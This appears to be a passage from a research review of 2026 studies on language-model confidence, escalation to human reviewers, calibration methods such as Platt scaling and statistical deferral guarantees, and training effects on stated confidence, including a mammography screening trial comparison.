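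Most prompts included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. It then received its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate the decision. The researchers ran 250 cases in most conditions.

Every model escalated less often as accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. To summarize each model's behavior, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as its implied threshold. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be the best choice.

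| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. The line is a crude summary because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy increased.

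The prompts behind these figures did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but a company would have trouble guessing them. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a company switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, its agent might almost stop asking for help on cases it used to escalate.

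Escalation also depended on the type of question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these, and including an accuracy figure made little difference for most models.

### Inferring how sure the models were

To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model then escalates 30% of cases, and it also escalated 30% when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90%, its inferred self-estimate is 90%. If its predictions are actually right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

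By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one Wikipedia comment condition.

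These figures are not stated confidence, and they depend on the assumption that a model needs to be equally sure with and without the accuracy figure. A model would look underconfident if it became more cautious when information was missing, and overconfident if it became more cautious when the prompt reminded it of possible errors. If a model's escalation rate hardly changes with accuracy, a small random difference in the rate can shift the self-estimate a lot.

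Overconfidence did not always lead to too little escalation. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, but its confidence threshold for acting was so high that it still tended to escalate.

### Teaching models to weigh the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds of two models. They told the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also had the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under this four-to-one ratio.

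| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without the costs, a model could make the lower-cost choice only if its usual threshold happened to lead to the same decision as a 75% threshold. Cost information alone helped GPT-5-mini but barely affected Qwen, which had to reason about the costs to use them. The percentages from the runs with more reasoning are less certain because those runs covered only 50 cases per condition.

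Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, convert it to an error rate and multiply that by the cost ratio. The model should escalate if the result is above 1, as it is with 70% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4 (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). The trained model chose correctly in every test case with the original wording, including those about films, which were not in the training data.

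When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the fine-tuned model estimated its own accuracy. It had learned to apply a cost rule, but not to judge how often it was right. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, for which the best thresholds are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always assumed 80% accuracy would act at the first two ratios and escalate at the others, and all six choices would be correct if its true accuracy were anywhere between 75% and 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is close to the model's typical accuracy, the fine-tuned model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

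Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, taught a similar rule using the models' own estimates. They asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then presented the same case in a new conversation with the penalty for each kind of error. Before training, the models changed their estimates when shown the penalties, and took actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Fine-tuning made their actions much more consistent with their estimates, even in subjects the training had not covered. But the training examples used each model's original estimates, so fine-tuning did not teach the models to make more accurate ones.

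### Evidence that confidence drives the choice

If confidence has little influence on whether a model asks for help, improving its calibration won't improve its decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this influence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts. They first measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer.

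GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its token probabilities had shown low confidence. Confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor tested. As in the escalation experiment, the implied thresholds varied widely, from 38% for Gemma 3 27B to 77% for GPT-4o.

To test whether confidence caused these choices, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity while it was answering. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored answering over declining with its activity on 25 where it favored answering only weakly. They then added the difference to Gemma's activity or subtracted it. Gemma normally declined 28% of the questions. Subtracting the difference raised this rate to as much as 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

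This is good evidence that the choice depends on something inside the model related to confidence. But the researchers selected the questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to declining, so the direction may partly represent that preference. That would make some of the effect unsurprising.

Confidence can also influence a decision even when it is a poor guide. The models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. It still helped predict when all four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

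*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found far less control. Ten models were told that a right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

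Software that applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence improved all ten scores on that exam. But the models were so overconfident that, at penalties of 10 or more, every model still averaged less than zero and would have scored higher by declining every question.

The instructions may explain why the two experiments gave such different results. Kumaran and colleagues either urged the models to avoid errors or gave them a threshold as a percentage, while Wang and colleagues left the models to work out a threshold from the penalty. But even the stated percentage had little effect on Gemma until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the prompt.

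### Inserted confidence and doubt

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let a model reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of its reasoning, as if the model had written it. The model could continue reasoning before it chose whether to answer or call a search tool.

Nine open models, tested on two sets of questions, called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

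These changes mostly affected the wrong questions. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong by itself, or switched to answering by itself on one it had got right. A median of 42% of changes met this standard, only two percentage points more than if the questions had been chosen at random.

The inserted sentences contained no information about the question, so a model that obeyed them would do no better than chance. The models often disregarded them, since complete obedience would have produced a difference of 100 points. But when a sentence changed a model's choice, the change had little to do with whether the model needed help. The models' own judgment still had some value. Without an inserted sentence, they called the tool more often on questions they got wrong by themselves than on questions they got right, by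 a median of 5.6 points.

The experiment suggests that preference training could make a model escalate less often, if reward models discourage expressions of doubt and the model's reasoning then contains fewer of them. Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences themselves, though, so their experiment doesn't show that a model's own expressions of doubt have the same effect.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

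*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point from either source, but consulting the expert could incur a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert lost at least half a point even if the expert was right. Answering alone could never score below zero, so it was the right choice however confident the model was. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

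All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was low, which agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' results. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, requests should have increased by 42 to 72 points, given the models' confidence. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

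The models could read and compare the numbers but had trouble combining them. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better option 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same option. When the prompt included the expected score of each option, this rose to between 83% and nearly 100%.

You et al. turned off step-by-step reasoning, which Qwen3.5-9B needed to use cost information in the escalation experiment. In a wider test that included commercial models, 16 of 46 models still asked for help on more than half of the questions at the highest charge.

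The models that Wang and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, answering when they should have declined. In both experiments, the models failed to adjust their choices to the penalties they had been given, rather than showing a consistent lean towards acting or asking for help.

Fine-tuning made the models tested by You and colleagues lose 59% to 87% fewer points through bad choices. It also made them less consistent. They more often changed their choice on the same question when the expert's accuracy and the penalties changed but the expected score from consulting stayed the same.

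You et al. also had software, rather than the model, choose whether to escalate. Eight models answered trivia questions, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the expert. The software compared each model's calibrated confidence in its answer with the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for escalating, and used the answer with the higher expected score. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. However, a rule that used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer did just as well. The improvement therefore came from accounting for the penalty correctly, and confidence in individual answers added nothing.

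## Confidence gates that worked, and the signals they used

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that if people review every answer, an AI agent can work no faster than its reviewers. A gate that safely skips even a third of the reviews is therefore worth having, and several teams have built one. Some used the model's stated confidence, while others used signals that chat assistant users never see, such as token probabilities or the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

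### Grading students' explanations

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested stated confidence on 2,100 grading decisions at Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit. High-school students explained their reasoning on a math problem to a chatbot, and a model judged whether each explanation met a criterion. Three experts judged the same explanations, and their majority vote counted as the right answer.

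A small model made each judgment first and stated its confidence. Software then escalated low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same company, a design known as a cascade. The gate works the same way as one that escalates to people, though no person reviewed any of the judgments here. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

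| Small model | AUROC | Different confidence values used | Kappa: small model | Kappa: larger model | Kappa: with gate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 36 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% |

Claude Haiku's gate closed about half of the gap to the larger model by escalating 7% of decisions, and it cost 76% less than using the larger model for every decision. Escalating a random 7% would have closed only about 7% of the gap.

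Gemini's gate fell short of its larger model by a statistically significant amount. Gemini gave at least 99% confidence to 87% of its decisions, and none of the thresholds Burleigh tried could separate those decisions. The few lower ratings were still informative, since escalating them closed about 60% of the gap to the larger model. Gemini's shortfall of 0.026 is also not clearly larger than Claude's, which was 0.017 with a 95% interval extending to 0.039.

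Burleigh attributes GPT-5.4-nano's many escalations to underconfidence. Underconfidence can't be the whole reason, because Burleigh chose each threshold by its results, so rescaling the confidence would have led to the same escalations. Weaker discrimination and a larger gap between the two models are more likely causes. Claude Haiku alone agreed with the experts slightly better than the GPT gate did, at less than half the cost.

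All three small models stated lower confidence when the experts disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.88 when the experts were unanimous and 0.62 when they split two to one, although a split vote is also a less reliable guide to the right answer.

### Correcting stated confidence with past results

Platt scaling, the correction that gave GPT's estimates of its own patches an ECE of 0.01, replaces a stated confidence $c$ with

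$$g(c) = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the reward model's loss, and a company fits $a$ and $b$ to past cases with known outcomes. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -2$, for example, 95% becomes 37% and 70% becomes 17%.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) applied Platt scaling to models that rate texts for social scientists. In one task, GPT-5-mini rated from 0 to 100 how much a text makes a reader feel in control. A rating counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human rating. Platt scaling cut the model's ECE from 0.624 to 0.005 and its Brier score from 0.527 to 0.130.

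The published scores imply that the model was still wrong most of the time, with only about 15% of its ratings close enough to count as right. Stating 15% confidence for every rating would give a Brier score of about 0.13, the same as the corrected confidence. As with the patches, the corrected confidence is therefore almost useless for a gate.

Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and argue that Platt scaling destroys the model's ability to discriminate. But Platt scaling preserves the order of the confidence values whenever $a$ is positive, so the model more likely had little ability to discriminate to begin with. They prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the order, but on this task it gave GPT-5-mini a Brier score of 0.251, about what a model gets by always stating 50%.

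A proof in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) explains that result. For a single stated confidence $c$, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, $\log[c/(1-c)]$, by the temperature $T$. If $c$ is above 50%, its log-odds are positive and stay positive after the division, so the scaled confidence stays above 50%. If a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, its ECE therefore exceeds 0.5 minus its accuracy at any temperature.

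Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. In 8 of the 22 combinations, ECE after temperature scaling was within about a percentage point of this floor. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 22.4% of questions about misconceptions correctly, which gives a floor of 0.276, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.060 because the intercept $b$ can move confidence below 50%.

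Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size.

Correcting the confidence numbers also can't fix a gate that keeps a biased set of cases. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes favored tighter or looser policy, then estimated how strongly the Fed's stance moved with inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086, and the model's labels gave 0.048. Keeping only the labels with more than 90% confidence lowered the slope to 0.026, even further from the human result. Having people label the rejected sentences instead of dropping them might have avoided this.

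### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold can look safe on past cases by chance. Suppose a gate accepts 50 test answers and all of them are right. If its true error rate were $R$, the chance of this would be $(1-R)^{50}$, which is 5% when $R$ is 5.8%. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely, so 5.8% is a reasonable upper limit on the true rate.

Shen uses the general form of this argument, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a gate accepts $n$ test answers and $k$ of them are wrong, the bound is the error rate $U$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is exactly $\delta$:

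$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,U^{j}(1-U)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, at most 5% of test sets will give a bound below the true error rate.

A company that tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances to find one that looks safe by luck, so Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 bounds then has at most a 0.25% chance of failing, so the chance that any fails is at most 5%. The guarantee therefore holds whichever threshold the company picks. In the example with 50 right answers, this correction raises the bound from 5.8% to 11.3%.

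The procedure then chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the company's error limit. If no threshold qualifies, the gate escalates everything. Recalibrating with Platt scaling on the same test answers doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because it doesn't change which answers each candidate threshold accepts.

Shen used 200 questions for each calibration set and checked the gates on separate questions. With a 20% error limit, only 3 of the 22 combinations received a threshold:

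| Model and questions | Error rate without a gate | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two models were accurate enough to meet the limit without a gate. The selection mattered only in the third case, and it was fairly inefficient. These figures imply that the gate caught about 71% of the errors by escalating 56% of the questions. One of the errors it caught was an answer to a legal question about domestic violence. The model had stated 90% confidence, which Platt scaling lowered to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%.

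When the error limit was 10%, no model received a threshold, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 candidate thresholds, a gate that accepted all 200 questions could make at most 8 errors (4%) and still pass. Qwen2.5-14B's true error rate on science was about 8%, which is within the limit but would usually produce about 16 errors. Proving that an 8% error rate is below 10% would take roughly 2,000 questions. The lack of a threshold therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

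The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration questions. It no longer applies when the population changes, as it did in the MRI test, from patients to healthy volunteers. When Shen took thresholds from the science questions and reused them on the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points.

### Option probabilities for sales quotes

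If a decision has a few fixed options, software can read the token probability of each option instead of asking the model how sure it is. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, built an assistant that does this for business sales. Whenever a customer asked for a change to a quote, the assistant had to decide whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to involve a manager. The decisions were simulated using public supply-chain data.

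Ordinary code calculated every price and profit margin. It sent a quote to the manager if the margin was below 5% or the discount above 8%, regardless of the language model's answer. For the other quotes, an open model with 35 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and the gate compared the probability the model gave its chosen option with a threshold. Liu and Du set the thresholds on separate cases to allow a 10% error rate.

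Of 1,512 test decisions, the fixed rules sent 42.5% to the manager and the gate sent 19.5% to a salesperson. The assistant handled the other 38.0%, or 574 decisions. In 53 of those it chose to call the manager, so 34.5% of all decisions were made without a human.

On the 574 decisions, the assistant chose the right commitment 89.4% of the time, the same rate as a program that followed only the pricing rules. The gate helped the assistant avoid risk, since it made 15 commitments whose margin fell below the 5% floor the next day, compared with 26 for the program. But 42 of the assistant's 53 calls to the manager were unnecessary.

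Liu and Du also had the same model state its confidence as a number. On whether to commit, the ECE was 0.125 for stated confidence and 0.016 for option probabilities. Option probabilities also ranked errors better: the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better, was 0.152 for stated confidence and 0.092 for option probabilities.

Part of that second difference comes from accuracy, because the model was right 79.5% of the time in the first setup and 73.8% in the second. A random ranking would give an area of about 0.205 in the first and 0.262 in the second. Option probabilities improved on a random ranking by 55% and stated confidence by 42%, so option probabilities still did better, but by less than in the raw figures.

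The low ECE is surprising for a post-trained model, given how badly post-training affected the calibration of token probabilities on MMLU. The prompt included eight similar past cases with their outcomes, but the model's accuracy on this question was about the same without them. The experiment doesn't show why calibration was so good.

### Training a model to mark its own answers

Developers who can retrain a model can build a confidence signal into it. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and the other "unconfident". They had the model answer training questions, attached the first token to its right answers and the second to its wrong ones, and fine-tuned the model on these labeled answers. They excluded the text of wrong answers from the loss, so the model learned to flag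 these answers without learning to give them.

The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token after a new answer, divided by the combined probability of both tokens. This score is continuous, so it avoids the ties that are common in stated confidence.

Chuang and colleagues used the score to escalate questions from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B. The table shows the share of questions the gate had to escalate to match the larger model's accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), elementary science (OpenbookQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exams (MedQA).

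| Signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Token probability | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

The difference from stated confidence is large, but fine-tuning on the same subjects may also have improved the small model's answers. The third row is a fairer comparison because its model was also fine-tuned. Confidence tokens still needed far fewer escalations, except on mathematics, where the difference was five points.

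Calibration was a poor guide to which signal would work. On the medical questions, token probabilities after fine-tuning were slightly better calibrated than confidence tokens (ECE of 0.059 versus 0.066), but the gate using token probabilities had to escalate twice as many questions. Confidence tokens worked less well on unfamiliar material. A model fine-tuned on OpenbookQA had to escalate about 70% of MMLU questions, compared with 39% for the model fine-tuned on MMLU.

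### Reading a model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether an answer is right. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide when a model running on a laptop or phone should pass a question to a person. They fine-tuned the model so that its internal state reflected whether its answers were right, then fitted one probe to the state before the answer and another to the state at the end of the answer.

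With Qwen 3.5 4B, the probe at the end of the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA and 0.92 on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 0.63 and 0.81 for the earlier probe. Access to the answer helped considerably on these short questions, but Kaddour and colleagues found no such improvement when coding models judged finished patches.

The model answered 85.7% of the MedQA questions correctly. The gate escalated 8.7% of the questions and caught 32% of the errors, nearly four times as many as random escalation would. By these figures, the error rate among the answers it did not escalate was still about 11%, down from 14.3%.

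When Alkiek and colleagues escalated exactly 10% of questions, the probe left fewer errors than confidence tokens or two measures based on token probabilities in five of six comparisons. On the reasoning problems, errors remained on 4.9% of all questions with the probe and 7.9% with confidence tokens. Alkiek and colleagues did not test stated confidence.

Probes also look promising for agents. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three open coding models on tasks in which an agent ran commands, database queries or Python code for up to ten turns. They trained a probe to predict success from the model's internal state, recorded at the end of each action and averaged over the run. They left out the final "submit" command so that the probe could not rely on it. A second method measured how the internal state changed between steps.

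The better of the two internal methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of task. Average token probability had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. A stronger alternative, which used 48 features of how token probabilities changed during the run, had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.80 but never beat the better internal method.

These figures are well above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for stated confidence in finished patches, but Kaddour and colleagues used different models and much harder tasks. Mammen and colleagues did not test stated confidence or run a gate. They trained and tested each probe on the same type of task, and Alkiek and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes transferred poorly between datasets.

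Probes and confidence tokens require access to the model's weights and a set of answers graded for correctness. A company that rents a commercial model can usually get the graded answers but not the weights.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Anyone can ask a model the same question several times and use the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues tested this on numerical ratings. They found the narrow range that contained the most answers and used the share of answers inside it as the confidence. This measure had a higher ECE than stated confidence for seven of eight models, including GPT-5-mini (0.654 compared with 0.466). A model can give almost the same wrong rating every time, which results in high confidence in a wrong answer.

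The comparison concerns calibration, so agreement between samples may still rank answers well, as it did for GPT-4 on trivia in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Repeated sampling also multiplies the compute needed for each decision, which defeats part of the purpose of a gate, and Burleigh rejected it for that reason.

### Question answering and software tasks

A small 2026 test gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both question-answering and software engineering tasks. Its 2,004 decisions covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common misconceptions and the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Confidence helped identify which answers needed review on the question sets but had little value on the software problems.

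Both models were old by 2026 standards, so the difference between the two kinds of work matters more than the precise figures. That difference is consistent with the weak results for coding agents on larger tests. The test also included agreement between repeated answers as a signal, but on only 110 decisions, too few to show whether it would make a better gate.

### A risk score for mammograms

The best evidence that a machine's score can safely reduce human review comes from breast cancer screening rather than from language models. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A randomized trial called MASAI compared this standard reading with reading supported by Transpara, software built to detect breast cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist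 and those with a high score to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. According to a January 2026 ecancer report on the trial, interim results also showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

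*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, again with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but this difference was not statistically significant.

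Those later diagnoses are especially important for judging a gate because they include cancers that a second radiologist might have caught. Counting them reveals mistakes among the cases that received less review. Most tests of language models have no such follow-up and use questions whose answers researchers already know.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it is not direct evidence for letting a model's answers stand without review. The score estimated the risk of cancer, whereas a confidence gate needs the chance that the model's answer is right. The software also helped radiologists read the images, so the trial can't separate how much of the improvement came from the way it allocated readings.

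### What the successful gates had in common

Every gate that worked used a signal that varied enough to separate cases near the threshold. Claude Haiku's 13 distinct confidence values were enough for this, but Gemini's three were too few. A company can therefore rule out some gates by counting how many decisions share the highest confidence value.

The models also got most cases right before any gating. Accuracy was about 80% on the sales quotes, 86% on the medical questions that Alkiek and colleagues used, and 92% for Claude Haiku's grading. At these accuracy levels, unlike on the open conjectures, even a signal that is only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones can be useful.

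The tasks were narrow, with a short list of possible answers and a clear way to mark them. This let the developers collect enough marked cases to choose a threshold for one model on one task. GPT-5's gate for bladder images met the same conditions, and it shows that a commercial model's stated confidence can be good enough for a gate when they hold.

Escalation also has to lead to a better decision. On the cases that Claude Haiku's gate escalated, the small model agreed with the experts with a kappa of only 0.21. The larger model reached 0.47 on the same cases, well below its 0.82 over all cases. The hardest cases for the small model were also hard for the larger one, and they may be hard for a human reviewer too. The tests on sales quotes and medical questions did not measure whether escalation improved decisions, because no one reviewed the escalated cases. Of the studies in this section,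 only the mammography trial measured how real reviewers performed.

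## Training models to state accurate confidence

When probes and confidence tokens are unavailable, a gate has to rely on the model's stated confidence. The developer can make that confidence more accurate by changing what training rewards.

### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Under this rule, "I don't know" always earns zero, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

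Most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found this rule in nine of them. A model that answers "I don't know" when unsure therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ with each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

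$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Announcing a penalty may not be enough, since the ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. Training would have to apply it too.

This argument explains why models guess when they could decline, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. RLVR scores only the answer, so experiments are needed to determine how it affects stated confidence.

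### Conflicting results on reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions about everyday knowledge and, separately, on 500 content moderation decisions. Their RLVR used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the results for the largest model after training on everyday knowledge, which did not include the science questions.

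| Training | Everyday knowledge: right | ECE | Science: right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| RLVR | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| RLVR with a repair | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |

RLVR raised accuracy the most but left the models extremely overconfident, as they had been before this training. Their average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy as for the PPO experiments, was 97% to 99% before RLVR and 98% to 100% after it. ECE fell slightly in all 12 comparisons, mainly because the models got more answers right.

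These figures are token probabilities for the final answer, measured after the model has written its reasoning. To find out why they were so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of the samples, the final answer had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no lower-probability answers to favor. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

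The final token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning and gives little information about whether it is right. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, so part of their better calibration may come from skipping that step rather than from the training method. The fix in the last row trains the final token directly, towards certainty after a right answer and towards equal probabilities for all options after a wrong one. The main results do not include AUROC, so they don't show whether either method would help a gate choose which cases to escalate.

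*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stated confidence and found that reinforcement learning could improve it. The study compared ordinary chat models, models fine-tuned on long examples of reasoning, and versions of those fine-tuned models further trained with reinforcement learning on code (14B) or mathematics (32B).

| Model | Competition math: right | ECE | AUROC | Short factual questions: ECE | AUROC |
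|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, chat | 11% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| 14B, reasoning examples | 47% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| 14B, then reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| 32B, chat | 10% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| 32B, reasoning examples | 66% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| 32B, then reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |

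The last row is the strongest evidence. The 32B model got fewer math problems right after reinforcement learning, yet its ECE fell and its AUROC rose, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Judging from the figures, its average stated confidence dropped from about 90% to 70%.

The benefit did not carry over to factual questions, where AUROC barely changed and the reasoning models rarely answered "I don't know". Across two sets of factual questions, the two chat models declined to answer 1,136 and 2,492 times, while the four reasoning models declined 63 to 103 times each. On the questions that only the reasoning models answered, they were right 2% to 4% of the time. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples removed most of the "I don't know" answers before the further reinforcement learning began.

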